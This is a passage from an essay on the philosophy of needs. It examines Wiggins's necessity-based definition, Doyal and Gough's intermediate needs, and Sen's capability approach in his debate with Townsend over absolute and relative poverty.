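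Linguists have arrived at a similar structure for different reasons. Shaw (2023), in *The Necessity of ‘Need’*, describes an account on which "she needs to drink" is true if she drinks in all the best of the accessible possibilities. The conversational context determines which possibilities are accessible and what makes some of them best. In the reconstruction, F determines which possibilities are accessible, and the standard of harm determines what makes some of them best.

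### A village with three sources of water

Suppose a household could get safe water from a well, a pipe or a tanker. Any one of them would be enough, but the family will fall ill if it has none. Of the eight possible combinations of sources, seven include at least one source and so prevent harm. Three of those seven don't include the pipe, so the household does not need the pipe.

Now suppose arsenic gets into the well and the tanker company closes. The household then escapes harm only if it has the pipe.

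| Claim about the household | All three sources possible | Only the pipe possible |
|---|---|---|
| It needs the pipe | False | True |
| It needs the well, the pipe or the tanker | True | True |
| It needs safe water | True | True |

In the last column all three claims are true, although they differ in how abstract they are. They would not all remain true if the family could put a rainwater tank on its roof. It would then no longer need the well, the pipe or the tanker, but it would still need safe water.

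In this example, the household's needs also depend on what counts as harm. If only death counts, dirty water might be enough. If a daughter missing school to carry water also counts, a distant well is not enough, and the household needs the pipe or the tanker.

The population matters too. Suppose nobody in a neighbouring household can walk as far as the well. That household needs the pipe or the tanker, while the first needs only one of the three sources. At the level of particular sources, both households need "the well, the pipe or the tanker", but a council that guaranteed this and then provided a well would leave the neighbours without water. The council would do better to guarantee safe water that each household can reach. McLeod's distinction between universal needs, such as food, and particular needs, such as one patient's need for dialysis, raises the same difficulty, since what everyone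 needs may not be enough for people whose bodies or circumstances are unusual.

The example ignores the fact that some people drink dirty water and stay well. There are therefore feasible futures in which the family has no safe water and escapes illness, so the definition, taken strictly, would imply that the family doesn't need safe water. Colton makes this objection with seatbelts and vaccines, which people need even though they might escape harm without them. The simplest repair is to count exposure to a serious risk as a harm, so that H excludes futures in which the family was merely lucky.

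### Insulin and the time-span

A person with type 1 diabetes makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body use sugar, and would soon die without an outside supply. In every feasible future in which she is alive and well next month, she has taken manufactured insulin. She therefore needs manufactured insulin this month.

She may not need manufactured insulin in twenty years. Some patients already have transplanted cells that make insulin. If such transplants could become routine, then in twenty years she will need either manufactured insulin or transplanted cells. She still needs manufactured insulin this month, because otherwise she won't live to have the transplant. And she always needs insulin in her blood, as everybody does. "Manufactured insulin", "manufactured insulin or transplanted cells" and "insulin" are three levels of abstraction, and only her need for the most specific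 one depends on the date.

Judging harm over a short time-span can also produce false needs. Colton describes someone with a painful dental appointment tomorrow. If we consider only tomorrow, he avoids harm only by skipping the appointment, so the definition implies that he needs to skip it. This is clearly wrong, since the treatment will spare him worse pain later. The time-span has to be long enough to include the treatment's benefits.

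Past cases are harder. Doctors first treated a patient with insulin in 1922, so a child with type 1 diabetes in 1900 had no feasible future in which she escaped harm, and H was empty. A version of the definition that requires at least one such future, as Colton's does, implies that she needed nothing. Most people would say she needed insulin badly but nobody could give it to her.

The right choice of F depends on why we are asking what someone needs. Wiggins restricts F to feasible futures because he is mainly interested in needs that people can claim from a government. To describe someone's predicament, we can include any physiologically possible future, in which case the child in 1900 did need insulin.

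### Why several levels can be true together

Necessity rules out descriptions of a need that are too specific, such as "the pipe" when the well would do, but it doesn't draw a single line between needs and satisfiers. McLeod's condition rules out descriptions that are too abstract, such as "having a physical body", because nobody could lack a body and still exist. Between these limits, many claims about what the same person needs may be true.

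Claims about necessity and substitutability are true only relative to a standard of harm, a range of futures and a population. Once a drafter has chosen these, the facts determine whether an item passes. Two drafters who know the same facts could still list different items because one is planning for the next five years and the other for the next fifty. Neither would be mistaken, and they could settle much of the dispute by saying which period they had in mind.

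People drafting a list of needs might still disagree about whether to write "vitamin C" or "nourishment", since both meet the definition. They could add a rule to list only the most specific items that meet it. That would suit a nutritionist planning rations, who has to know about each vitamin, but it would suit a constitution less well, because the list would be very long and scientists would keep adding to it. The definition gives no reason to prefer either the specific list or a more general one.

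Colton makes a different objection, that the definition recognises too few specific needs. He imagines someone stranded in the desert at sunset in shorts and a T-shirt. She seems to need warm clothes, a campfire and a dune buggy to drive to safety. But since any one of them would save her, Wiggins's definition implies that she needs only something to keep her warm or get her out. Colton proposes instead that a person needs something if, with it, her life would be less unsatisfactory for a time and better on the whole than without it. Since she has nothing else to hand, the clothes, the fire and the buggy all count. A green dune buggy counts too, and Colton thinks it would be pointless, but not false, to say that she needs one.

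Colton's test is probably closer to how people talk in an emergency, and a rescuer can use it to work out what would help. It is less suitable for a list of guarantees, because it would give the stranded woman a claim to three things when one would be enough. The article *Medical need and health need* similarly distinguishes problems that medicine could address, those it addresses best and those only medicine can address. Wiggins's definition is the strict "only" version, so it can be used to separate needs from satisfiers.

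Even when a general claim of need is true, some forms of the thing needed may not help. Colton imagines a passenger on a plane that is going down. If she needs to put on a parachute and jump, it seems to follow that she needs to jump, but jumping would kill her if there were no parachutes on board. On the set version, she wouldn't need to put on a parachute and jump in that case, because no feasible future would include a parachute. The example is still a useful warning, because a household that needs safe water needs water, and an official who took this to mean that any water would do could poison the household.

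### Whether "acceptable" makes need a moral judgment

Needs are supposed to give people moral claims that rest on facts. If we have to decide which futures are acceptable before we can say what anyone needs, the argument looks circular. Suppose girls in the village could fetch water by walking four hours a day. Someone who finds this acceptable will say the household doesn't need the pipe, and someone who finds it unacceptable may say it does. Both accept that the household could get water without the pipe, but they disagree about whether it is acceptable for the girls to walk that long to fetch it.

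This is not a problem for Wiggins, who expects claims of absolute need to be partly evaluative. But a better reply is that anything a person needs when F is wide, she also needs when F is narrower, as long as she can still escape harm in some way. We can therefore begin with an F that includes every future that anyone in the dispute would accept. Whatever the household needs on that assumption, it needs on everyone's assumptions. By this test, the household needs safe water but not the pipe. The moral disagreement therefore mainly affects the more specific claims, and we can identify which ones.

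The standard of harm is harder to protect. Brandon worries that if "need" always refers to one fixed idea of harm, officials will keep asking "do you really need that?" until only survival is left. He would rather that people always said what they need a thing for. The set version goes some way towards this, since nobody can work out what is in H without saying what counts as harm. But it can't stop an official from choosing a mean standard. (If harm means impaired participation in social life, as it does for Doyal and Gough, H will contain far fewer futures than if it means death.)

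### Whether "or" makes the test too easy

A need for something specific implies a need for anything more general, so the household that needs safe water also needs "safe water or a Ferrari". This is silly but true on the definition, because the household has one or the other in every future in which it escapes harm. If a list of needs allowed such claims, almost anything could appear on it as one of the alternatives.

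The remedy is to remove any alternative that isn't needed to make the claim true. The Ferrari should go, because the claim is still true without it. Removing the tanker from "the well, the pipe or the tanker" would make the claim false, because in one of the futures the household relies on the tanker alone. This rule restricts what belongs on a list without changing which claims are true.

Officials can also misuse alternatives to deny a need. An official might say that villagers don't need a clinic, because they need either a clinic or a rich relative who will pay for treatment abroad. An alternative should count only if it is available to the people concerned. A family with no rich relative has no feasible future in which one pays, so it still needs the clinic.

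Knowing why the alternatives work also helps. The foods that prevent scurvy all contain vitamin C, and the well, the pipe and the tanker all supply water without dangerous germs or poisons. When scientists can identify a shared property like this, they have a reason to group the alternatives and can predict which new ones will work. It is less clear what lessons, apprenticeships and memorised scripture would need to have in common to all meet a need for education, so this part of the reply is weaker for social needs.

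### When the alternatives disappear

If a company buys the well and the tanker and shuts them both, the household needs the company's pipe. It may seem that anything can become a need in this way, and that claims of need only reflect who controls the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related suspicion that a need may be only a desire that society has come to expect people to satisfy, since people once thought of refrigeration, central heating and computers as things one might want and now often call them needs.

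But the family needs the pipe, whoever shut the well, because they will fall ill without it. Closing off alternatives makes something a need only if it was already one of the ways to avoid harm. If all but one brand of cola went off the market, nobody would need the remaining brand, because people can give up cola without harm.

Colton's criticism of Wiggins brings out a weakness in the set version: the sets record what accompanies safety, not what causes it. If the company fits a blue meter to every pipe, the household has a blue meter in every future in which it escapes harm, so the set version implies that it needs one. Colton's remedy compares how the household's life would go with and without the thing. If the same water would flow through a pipe with no meter, the household doesn't need the meter, even if the company never offers such a pipe.

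Separating the general claim from the specific one also makes the change in the village easier to understand. The household needed safe water all along, and it came to need the pipe only when the company shut the other sources. The council could subsidise the pipe or reopen the well. Which is better depends partly on how entrenched the need for the pipe is, meaning how long it would take to reopen the well. The same choice arises when a new technology becomes popular and the older services close. If the council lists only the pipe as a need, it may make the company's monopoly permanent, but if it lists only safe water, the household may have nothing to drink while the council discusses the well. It would do better to list safe water as the standing need and the pipe as what the household needs until another source opens.

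## Doyal and Gough's middle level of universal satisfier characteristics

A council that lists "safe water" as a standing need describes it more specifically than "health" and more generally than "the pipe". In *A Theory of Human Need*, Doyal and Gough (1991) built their theory around descriptions at this middle level, which they thought scientific evidence could identify. They already knew of the dilemma Soper describes in her review, and the middle level was meant to resolve it.

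### From serious harm to health and autonomy

In his 2014 chapter *Lists and thresholds*, Gough equates being seriously harmed, or disabled in pursuing one's own vision of the good, with being unable to take part properly in social life. He reasons that people achieve all their goals, even private ones, through dealings with others. He therefore calls participation in some form of life, without serious arbitrary limitations, "our most basic human interest".

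Doyal and Gough next ask what anyone must have to participate in any form of life, and they take their answer from Kant. To act and be responsible for what she does, a person must have a living body and the mental competence to deliberate and choose. Someone in a deep coma is alive but can't do anything, so the first basic need is physical health rather than survival alone. The second is autonomy, the ability to make informed choices about what to do and how to do it.

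Autonomy in turn depends on a person's mental health, on how well she understands her own culture, and on her opportunities to take part in activities central to every society, such as production and raising children. Because autonomy depends partly on cultural understanding, what this universal need requires varies between cultures. A Tuareg herder and a Tokyo accountant both have to know what the people around them expect, but those expectations differ. Gough accepts that these skills vary and says that observers can still judge objectively whether someone has them.

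Doyal and Gough also recognise a higher level of autonomy, which they call critical autonomy. A person has it if she can compare her culture's rules with those of other cultures, work with other people to change her own culture's rules and, in the extreme case, move to another culture. Critical autonomy also requires some political freedom.

### Characteristics instead of goods

Health and autonomy are still too abstract for a ministry to budget for, and the things that provide them differ from place to place. Gough admits that if the theory stopped here, it would "land us back with a relativism". To avoid this, Doyal and Gough looked at the properties of satisfiers rather than the satisfiers themselves.

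This idea came from the economist Kelvin Lancaster, who proposed in 1966 that consumers want goods for their characteristics. A meal has nutritional and aesthetic characteristics, and different meals combine them in different proportions. Amartya Sen added a further stage, what a person manages to do or be with those characteristics. Doyal and Gough took the analysis from Sen and extended it to services, activities and relationships, but counted only characteristics that serve health or autonomy, whether or not anyone wants them.

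A satisfier characteristic is a property that contributes to health or autonomy in at least one culture, and a universal satisfier characteristic does so in every culture. Training that leads to a certificate may widen a young person's opportunities in Germany but not in a society without formal jobs, so "leads to a certificate" is a satisfier characteristic but not a universal one. An example of a universal one is "supplies energy to the body". Because a universal characteristic must contribute in every culture, learning about another culture can remove items from the universal list but never add any, although new medical evidence can do either.

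Gough groups the universal characteristics into eleven intermediate needs and says roughly which basic need each one serves:

- Physical health: appropriate health care; safe birth control and child-bearing; protective housing; nutritional food and clean water; a non-hazardous physical environment; a non-hazardous work environment.
- Autonomy: a secure childhood; significant primary relationships; physical security; economic security; appropriate education.

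The last level consists of local satisfiers, such as rice, a felt tent or a village midwife. To keep meeting anyone's needs, societies also have to produce things, raise children, pass on their culture and maintain some political authority, but Gough treats these preconditions as features of groups rather than needs of individuals.

### Calories, shelter and sex

Gough's only criterion for including something in the list is whether it "universally and positively contributes to physical health and autonomy". Calories meet it, though he specifies "for a specified group of people" because a child and a lumberjack need different amounts. He adds that cold and heavy labour raise people's food requirements, so better housing can replace a little food. This is one of the few cases where he lets one intermediate need substitute for another.

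Housing meets the definition because of what it does for the people inside. Gough's examples are shelter from the elements and protection from animals that carry disease. In 2014 he wrote that all dwellings have these characteristics in common, to varying degrees. *Sufficiency as a Value Standard*, his 2023 paper, says only that all dwellings "aim to have" them. The second version is more accurate, since plenty of houses let in mosquitoes, but the definition doesn't require all dwellings to have these characteristics or to aim for them. A feature that all dwellings share, such as having an inside, doesn't necessarily benefit health. Keeping out mosquitoes that carry malaria protects people wherever such mosquitoes live, even if most houses there fail to do it.

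Sexual relationships fail the test, however common they are, because some people live healthy and autonomous lives without them. But here Gough has switched from asking whether something contributes to health and autonomy to asking whether it is necessary for them, and something can contribute without being necessary. For example, fluoride toothpaste protects teeth in every culture, yet someone who eats almost no sugar may keep healthy teeth without it.

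The stricter question also casts doubt on one item on the list, "safe birth control and child-bearing". A woman who is celibate all her life can be healthy and autonomous without birth control or a midwife. If people like her show that nobody needs sex as such, they seem to show the same about this item. Doyal and Gough could reply that the need is conditional, since anyone who may become pregnant needs these things in every culture, just as the figure for calories applies to a specified group. This is a good reply, but somebody could equally specify a group of people who are miserable without sex. The two cases differ because unsafe childbirth kills and disables women, whereas celibacy seldom does comparable harm. The test therefore relies on a judgment about how bad the harm is, as well as on evidence from different cultures.

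### Tuberculosis and depression

A relativist could object earlier in the argument by denying that "health" means the same thing everywhere. If one community blames an illness on bacteria and another on witchcraft, they may not seem to have the same illness. Doyal and Gough answer that people with tuberculosis will be disabled in some of the same ways, whatever they call the disease and however they explain it. They will also try to get better, and will think of their condition as abnormal unless something like a famine or plague has made most of their neighbours ill too.

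The argument works because people can recognise the harm without agreeing about its cause, but it supports the basic need for health more directly than it supports the middle level. People can know that tuberculosis is disabling everywhere without knowing what they need in response. Early in the twentieth century, doctors prescribed rest and fresh air, with doubtful results, and only antibiotics made the disease reliably curable. Doyal and Gough accept this limitation and expect the list of intermediate needs to change as medical and anthropological knowledge grows.

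Depression is a harder case, because no laboratory test identifies it and people describe it in different ways. Gough reports a common core of symptoms in all cultures, including hopelessness, indecisiveness, a sense of futility and lack of energy. These symptoms lead to the same kinds of disability even where people interpret them in incompatible ways.

Work by the psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman partly supports this. In 1980 he examined patients in Hunan whose doctors had diagnosed neurasthenia, or nervous exhaustion. Most met American criteria for depression, although they complained mainly of headaches, poor sleep and other bodily symptoms. But Kleinman warned that researchers who take a checklist from one culture to another will find people who fit it, whether or not it picks out a real condition there. Doyal and Gough's argument is therefore safer if it concerns what people can't do rather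 than their diagnosis, because neighbours can see that a woman has stopped working and looking after her children without using American diagnostic criteria.

In her review of *A Theory of Human Need*, Soper (1993) notes that the theory presupposes a consensus about what people are like when they are flourishing and unharmed. Doyal and Gough reply that denying this consensus goes against deep moral convictions throughout the world. If needs were only preferences, they say, nobody could object to Huxley's *Brave New World*, where drugs, sex and ignorance keep everyone content. This example shows that most people think contentment is not enough, but not that they agree on what is missing.

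### Sweden, Costa Rica and Sri Lanka

Doyal and Gough set the standard for health and autonomy at an optimum, rather than at a bare minimum or whatever a particular culture considers normal. This optimum has two versions. At the participation optimum, people have enough health and autonomy to choose their activities within their own culture, and can acquire the abilities those activities require. At the critical optimum, they can also question their way of life, take part in politics to change it, or join another culture.

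These definitions don't give a number, so Doyal and Gough used the best-performing country as the standard, which in the late 1980s was Sweden. Poorer countries could not match Sweden straight away, so Doyal and Gough also proposed a "constrained optimum", the best that countries at a similar level of development had achieved. Costa Rica set this standard for middle-income countries and Sri Lanka for poor ones.

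This method has the advantage that nobody can call the standard impossible, but the best performer may still be doing badly. In 1900 Sweden had one of the lowest infant mortality rates in the world, yet roughly one Swedish baby in ten died before its first birthday. Gough partly addresses this by allowing a higher standard where one is materially feasible. He also concedes that the countries setting his standard hardly provide the independent moral threshold with which the theory began.

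Soper objects that the Swedish standard might be too high, because other peoples and future generations could not all use as much energy as Sweden does or afford such extravagant institutions. Gough replies that "ought" implies "can", and that the constrained optimum allows for a world able to provide less. He recognises that this raises a difficult issue, because the theory began with what people require to participate and has moved to what everyone could in practice have. The problem seems more serious than he allows. If a drought makes it impossible to feed everybody, people don't need less food, just as the diabetic child in 1900 did not need less insulin.

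Paul Wetherly argued in 1996 that a standard that changes through history must also be relative to culture. Gough answers that at any time there is one body of best knowledge that people anywhere can appeal to, so the theory is "relative in time but absolute in space". This claim is true of the Swedish standard, but the constrained optimum set a lower standard for Sri Lanka than for Sweden in the same year. Doyal and Gough could still defend the claim if they held that Sri Lankans needed as much as Swedes and used the constrained optimum only to judge how well a poor country's government was using its resources.

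### The point of no further benefit

Intermediate needs have a different kind of threshold, the smallest amount that produces the optimum level of health and autonomy. Doyal and Gough call this threshold the *minimum optimorum*, or "minopt". They assume that each extra amount of food or housing does a little less good than the one before, until more brings no benefit. Sometimes more is harmful, as with vitamins A and D, which are poisonous in large doses and so have a maximum as well as a minimum.

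Gough calls the relationship asymptotic, which strictly means that the curve gets closer and closer to a ceiling without reaching it. Suppose the health a person gains from an amount x of some satisfier is

h(x) = H(1 − e^(−kx)),

where H is the most she could gain and k measures how quickly the benefits tail off. Getting 95 per cent of H takes about 3/k units, and getting 99 per cent takes about 4.6/k, which is over half as much again. No amount gives her all of it. On a curve like this there is no point of no further benefit, and somebody has to decide when the remaining benefit is too small to pursue.

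This hardly matters where the curve flattens early, as it does for the amount of vitamin C that prevents scurvy. *What is required for a post-growth model?* (2025) recommends such saturation curves for modelling material satisfiers in general, because the returns to extra consumption fall rapidly beyond a certain level. But Gough names exceptions. In health care, huge resources can still bring marginal improvements, and the same is true to a lesser extent of education and economic security. Deciding when to stop in these areas can involve a large part of a government's budget. Davies (2024), in *What do 'humans' need?*, doubts more generally that universal goods can keep thresholds from being arbitrary, partly because the thresholds they justify may be too low.

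### Over-reach and parsimony

Gasper (1996), in *Needs and basic needs*, argued that the theory claims both too much and too little. He called the first fault over-reach. Doyal and Gough derive basic needs from the avoidance of serious harm, but then use them to support political freedom and the best possible health care. Gasper thought that critical autonomy needed a separate and stronger defence. The best possible health care also raises moral problems as well as financial ones when medicine can keep elderly people alive at vast expense.

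The charge is fair if harm means impaired participation. A nun who has lost her faith but has nowhere else to go may carry out every duty in the convent without difficulty. Her participation is not impaired, yet she can't live as she thinks she should. Doyal and Gough also define harm as disablement in pursuing one's own vision of the good, and that definition does cover her. Critical autonomy therefore has some basis in the theory, but only if the two definitions of harm differ, and Gough takes them to be equivalent.

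Gasper also objected that the list is too parsimonious, because confining it to what everyone must have in order to participate leaves out sex and religion, which are central to many people's lives. Soper similarly called it "somewhat puritanical and limited". These omissions are partly an effect of the level of abstraction, since Doyal and Gough can exclude nearly anything by describing it specifically and bring most of it back under a broader heading. "Sexual relationships" is not on the list, but "significant primary relationships" is, and for many people a sexual relationship is the most significant one they have. "Religion" would fail the test because many atheists are healthy and autonomous, but "understanding one's own culture" passes, and in some places religion is a large part of that culture.

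Gasper's remedy was to keep two separate lists, a narrow one of minimum requirements that most people could agree on and a broader one for human flourishing. In his 2007 chapter, he argues more generally that each criterion of priority, from bare survival to flourishing, produces its own list of needs.

Gough accepts that the criticism is "well taken" but replies that it applies even more strongly to Nussbaum, which may be true but doesn't help his own theory. He also argues that the distinction between ordinary and critical autonomy already provides a firm basis for two standards. The distinction does separate the two standards, but there is only one list of intermediate needs, and the list's wording doesn't show which standard each item has to meet.

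### "Appropriate" and other labels

Most of the eleven labels contain an adjective. "Protective", "safe" and "non-hazardous" describe a result that researchers can check. For example, housing is not protective if the people in it freeze. Gough uses "appropriate" for health care and education, but the word doesn't describe a result. Health care and education are also two of the three areas in which he finds it hard to say when more stops helping.

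Doyal and Gough could say that education is appropriate when it produces the optimum level of autonomy, but they have two optima. A girl might learn everything she needs for life in her village from her mother and aunts. To compare the village's rules with other people's, or to leave, she would have to learn about other places and perhaps another language. Gough says that cultural understanding requires teachers and teaching that encourages enquiry, which suggests he has this second kind of education in mind. Still, two governments could both adopt the word "appropriate" and provide very different schooling.

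The middle level therefore solves much of the problem for food, water and shelter, because health provides a fairly independent check on how much is enough and which forms will do. For education and much of health care, the problem remains in deciding what counts as "appropriate".

Even for food, the definition doesn't settle whether to list "vitamin C" or "nourishment", since both meet it. Doyal and Gough acknowledge that their list, like all taxonomies, is "in one sense arbitrary" and that its headings are "verbal wrappings" for collections of characteristics. More headings would make the list less ambiguous but harder to take in.

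The items on the list have an empirical basis even though the number of headings is arbitrary. Gough's 2014 chapter lists eleven intermediate needs, but a table in the same chapter has only ten because it combines the work environment with the physical environment. This doesn't change what anyone needs. Miners need air without silica dust however many headings the list has, because medical evidence shows that inhaling the dust causes silicosis.

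The same table also changes "appropriate education" to "basic education". Unlike rearranging the headings, this rewording can alter what people may claim, because a government could use the phrase "basic education" to justify closing its secondary schools.

Treating each heading as a single item can also be misleading. Gough holds that extra provision for one intermediate need generally can't make up for a shortage in another. The same is true of food and clean water, which share a heading, because no amount of food protects a family from cholera in its water. It is also true within food, since the refugees who developed scurvy in Somalia and Sudan had food that lacked vitamin C. The rule against trade-offs should therefore apply to each characteristic within a heading.

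### Gough's later work and global minimums

Gough has kept the theory largely intact. In 2023 he called the eleven categories "not necessarily a final list" and wrote that universal satisfier characteristics enable social participation as well as health and autonomy. This addition could lengthen the list, since presentable clothes may help someone take part in social life but do little for her health. On his website, *Meeting Needs within Limits*, he says his current subject is sufficiency, by which he means the space between a floor, where people's needs are met, and a ceiling, above which consumption is excessive.

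Gough points out that there is no global forum where people could agree on particular satisfiers, so researchers who want to set a minimum for the whole world have to rely on the middle level, intermediate needs. *The labour and resource use requirements of a good life for all* (2024) describes how Rao and Min drew on Doyal and Gough's list, along with several other theories, to define "decent living standards". Gough lists their categories as nutrition, shelter, hygiene, clothing, health care, education, communication and information, and mobility. They cover only material requirements, so they leave out close relationships and a secure childhood.

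Joel Millward-Hopkins and colleagues used these standards to estimate that a decent life takes 13 to 18.4 gigajoules of energy per person per year. National averages now range from under 5 to over 200. To calculate their estimate, they had to be far more specific than Doyal and Gough. They assumed 50 litres of clean water per person per day, homes kept at about 20°C and education from age 5 to 19. Medical evidence about thirst, hygiene and cold can support the first two figures, at least roughly. But the definition of a universal satisfier characteristic doesn't imply that education should end at 19 rather than 14.

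## Capabilities as the fixed level and goods as the variable one

An amount of goods or services, such as litres of water or years of schooling, may suit one country and be wrong for another. In *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, the economist Amartya Sen (1983) proposed instead using the same standard everywhere for what people are able to do, such as get enough nourishment or appear in public without shame. The goods they need for this can differ between countries, and between people in the same country.

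### From a bicycle to getting around

Sen explains the idea with a bicycle. A bicycle is a commodity, and one of its characteristics is that it provides transport. Someone who has a bicycle can usually get around in ways she otherwise couldn't, and this ability is a capability. She may also enjoy getting around, and economists call that pleasure utility.

Sen thinks the standard of living consists of capabilities. Counting bicycles, or the transport they provide, is misleading because some owners have a disability that prevents them from riding. Measuring pleasure is also misleading because people can be happy with very little. A man who can't move about may still delight in every rainbow he sees, and Sen would call him happy but wouldn't say he had a high standard of living.

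Doyal and Gough's middle level consists of characteristics, so Sen's fixed level is one step closer to the person. The step matters even for food. Sen reports that people in the Indian state of Kerala ate fewer calories on average than people in any other state, yet lived the longest. He attributes this partly to distribution and medical care, but also to physical differences, since Punjabis are larger and need more food. Older and disabled people may need no more food than anyone else, but they may need far more money to get around or take part in local life.

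### Linen shirts and televisions

Sen writes that poverty is "an absolute notion in the space of capabilities" but often relative in the space of commodities, where a "space" is the kind of thing being compared. His main example comes from Adam Smith, who observed in 1776 that the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen, but that by his own time a day-labourer in most of Europe would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Smith added that custom had also made leather shoes necessary in England. In Scotland the poorest men needed them but the poorest women could go barefoot without discredit, and in France neither sex needed them.

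The labourer needs a shirt because other people have shirts, but on Sen's reading he wants not to be ashamed, regardless of how ashamed his neighbours are. Sen compares this with wanting to enjoy an uncrowded beach, an example based on the economist Fred Hirsch's work. You can enjoy the beach only if you know about it and most people don't, but you want the quiet rather than an advantage over other people.

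Some of Sen's other examples don't involve shame. Where most families have cars, bus services may be poor, so a family without a car may be unable to get around. Where most families have refrigerators, shops may change in ways that make it hard to manage without one. Sen credits Theo Cooper with observing that a child in Western Europe or North America might be unable to follow lessons without a television at home. A British pupil would then need a television to meet the same need for education that a Tanzanian pupil could meet without one.

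The television is a less convincing example than the car. A British pupil without one might fall behind her class and still learn as much as a Tanzanian pupil who keeps up with his. If we count her as deprived but not him, we are not holding them to the same standard of learning. Sen could say that the constant capability is keeping up at one's own school, but keeping up requires more knowledge in some countries than in others. Sen says he has no view on whether the British child ends up better educated, and in a footnote he calls education an intermediate case because its requirements vary less than those of self-respect.

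### An illustration: two towns and their poverty lines

A fixed capability can produce a moving poverty line. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that to appear in public without shame, a person needs "clothing" (here meaning everything custom requires) worth half the local median income. An adequate diet costs 600 a year everywhere, and the example leaves out all other needs.

If *m* is the median income, someone needs an income of at least *m*/2 to avoid shame and at least 600 to eat adequately. To do both, she needs 600 + *m*/2.

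| | Poorer town | Richer town |
|---|---|---|
| Median income | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Income needed to avoid shame | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Income needed for an adequate diet | 600 | 600 |
| Income needed for both | 1,600 | 10,600 |
| Income needed for both, as a share of the median | 80% | 53% |

The capabilities are the same in both towns. The line for avoiding shame is always half the median, so it looks purely relative, while the line for nutrition is fixed. The combined line is 10,600 in the richer town, about 6.6 times as high as in the poorer one, although the median is ten times as high.

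If every income in the poorer town halves, the median falls to 1,000, and a poverty line set at half the median falls to 500. A woman whose income drops from 1,100 to 550 stays above the line but can no longer afford an adequate diet. Sen's real example is the Dutch "hunger winter" of 1944–45, when starvation was so widespread that comparing the Dutch only with one another would have missed much of it. He adds that customs don't adjust at once when people become poorer, so the cost of avoiding shame wouldn't fall immediately either.

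Much here depends on the assumption that avoiding shame costs half the median in both towns. The European Union and the OECD use poverty lines at a fixed percentage of average income, and Dunn (2021), in *Necessities Laid Bare*, asks what could justify them. He cites the economist Martin Ravallion, who argued that a purely relative line requires assuming that taking part in society costs the same share of income everywhere, that people with the same relative position are equally well off however rich their country is, or both. Ravallion doubted both assumptions and thought the share would be lower in richer countries.

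The evidence mostly supports him. Dunn reviewed surveys that ask the public which items are necessities. Real incomes in Britain grew considerably between 1983 and 2012, but the telephone was the only item that the public called a necessity in the last survey after rejecting it in an earlier one. Respondents in Benin, Gabon, Liberia and Mali voted that electricity, a radio and being able to buy a television were necessities, although the four countries' incomes per head added together were less than half of Britain's. These surveys record opinions, which may differ from what people would be ashamed to lack.

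Spending on ceremonies suggests the same conclusion. Sen thought that taking part in the life of a poor community might require "very little indeed". But Bao and Liao (2021), in *Capability Approach*, cite research in two villages in Karnataka, in southern India, where families spent an average of nearly seven years' income on a daughter's wedding and dowry. They also report that families in South Africa typically spent 40 per cent of a year's household income on an adult's funeral. Sen's thesis is compatible with all these findings because it doesn't specify how fast the cost of a capability rises with income, which researchers have to find out for each capability.

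### York and the argument with Townsend

Sen was responding to a dispute about how much poverty remained in Britain after the war. Seebohm Rowntree had studied York three times, using a poverty line based on what families needed for physical efficiency. According to Sen, the share of the city's working class who were poor by the same standard fell from 31 per cent in 1936 to under 3 per cent in the survey published in 1951. Peter Townsend, using a line 40 per cent above the basic national assistance rate plus rent, found that one Briton in seven was poor in 1960.

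The standard was only roughly the same. Dunn quotes Townsend's observation that Rowntree's revisions to his poverty line fell midway between the rise in prices and the rise in wages. The York figures also cover only the working class. Boltvinik, in *Peter Townsend y el rumbo de la investigación sobre pobreza*, gives 18 per cent and 1.5 per cent for the city's whole population. Boltvinik adds that Townsend found 4.1 per cent of people in poverty when he applied Rowntree's criteria to a national survey from 1953. Townsend's figure for 1960 is more than three times that, and most of the difference probably comes from the higher poverty line.

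Townsend had challenged the York findings as a young research assistant, and a British Academy memoir records that most people thought he won a debate with their authors. By 1979 he had a general theory. He held that any rigorous account of how society determines needs "dissolves the idea of 'absolute' need". Townsend, in *Conceptualising Poverty*, explains that people have needs because they are parents, neighbours, friends and citizens, and that earlier researchers had wrongly treated needs as mainly physical. He applied this even to food. Tea has no nutritional value, but he counted it among the things British families needed, because drinking it was a widespread custom with social and psychological functions. (Smith, whom Townsend cited as a forerunner, did not count tea as a necessary.)

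Sen replied that needs can be absolute without staying fixed over time. Boltvinik agrees on this point, noting that what changes in Townsend's argument is the "necessities of life", which are satisfiers. Townsend's definition of deprivation also has a constant part. He says people are deprived if they can't get the living conditions that let them play the roles and follow the customs their society expects of them. This requirement applies everywhere, even though the roles differ. Sen concluded that Townsend had been estimating what it costs to meet the same absolute need in different places.

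Townsend (1985), in *A sociological approach to the measurement of poverty*, rejected this attempt at reconciliation. Sen had written that starvation and hunger count as poverty whatever the relative picture looks like, and Bao and Liao quote Townsend as finding this passage "wholly unacceptable". He argued that people in every society sometimes put other drives before hunger, and that Sen had given no scientific criteria for ranking needs. Boltvinik reports that Townsend also thought hunger was itself relative and social, and feared that Sen's "minimalism" would encourage governments in rich countries to treat meagre benefits as more than enough. Dunn quotes Townsend's own view that society, and especially the state, is "creating or 'manufacturing'" needs while it also distributes the resources to meet them.

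Sen (1985), in *A Sociological Approach to the Measurement of Poverty*, answered that deprivation has to be "judged absolutely", and that comparing a person with her neighbours is not enough. If a woman can't satisfy her hunger, she is poor even if everyone around her is just as hungry. Bao and Liao point out that this differs slightly from his 1983 claim. He argued then that people's relative incomes don't settle whether they are poor, and in 1985 he said the same of their relative capabilities.

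Sen's argument about hunger is stronger than Townsend's. Sen hadn't ranked food above other needs, and his examples of shame and participation show that he wasn't a minimalist. Boltvinik notes that Townsend never discussed the distinction between capabilities and commodities, on which Sen's case depends. Townsend's objection about shame is harder to answer, because he held that perceptions depend on the beliefs of particular groups, so researchers have to check them against something they can observe.

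Education is also a difficult case for Sen. Bao and Liao argue that a high-school diploma is worth less to a job-seeker once most other applicants have one, so a fixed level of schooling can't be an absolute standard. Sen could reply that the constant capability is being able to get decent work, and that the diploma is only a means to it. This reply is reasonable, but a theorist who can always move to a further purpose or a broader description will never have to concede that a need varies.

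### Whether "avoiding shame" is universal only because it is abstract

"Dressing as custom requires" and "owning whatever one's neighbours own" apply in every society, but they are no more informative than Kluckhohn's claim that all peoples prize their own norms. If "avoiding shame" were another phrase of this kind, Sen's absolute capability would be Townsend's relative need under a different name.

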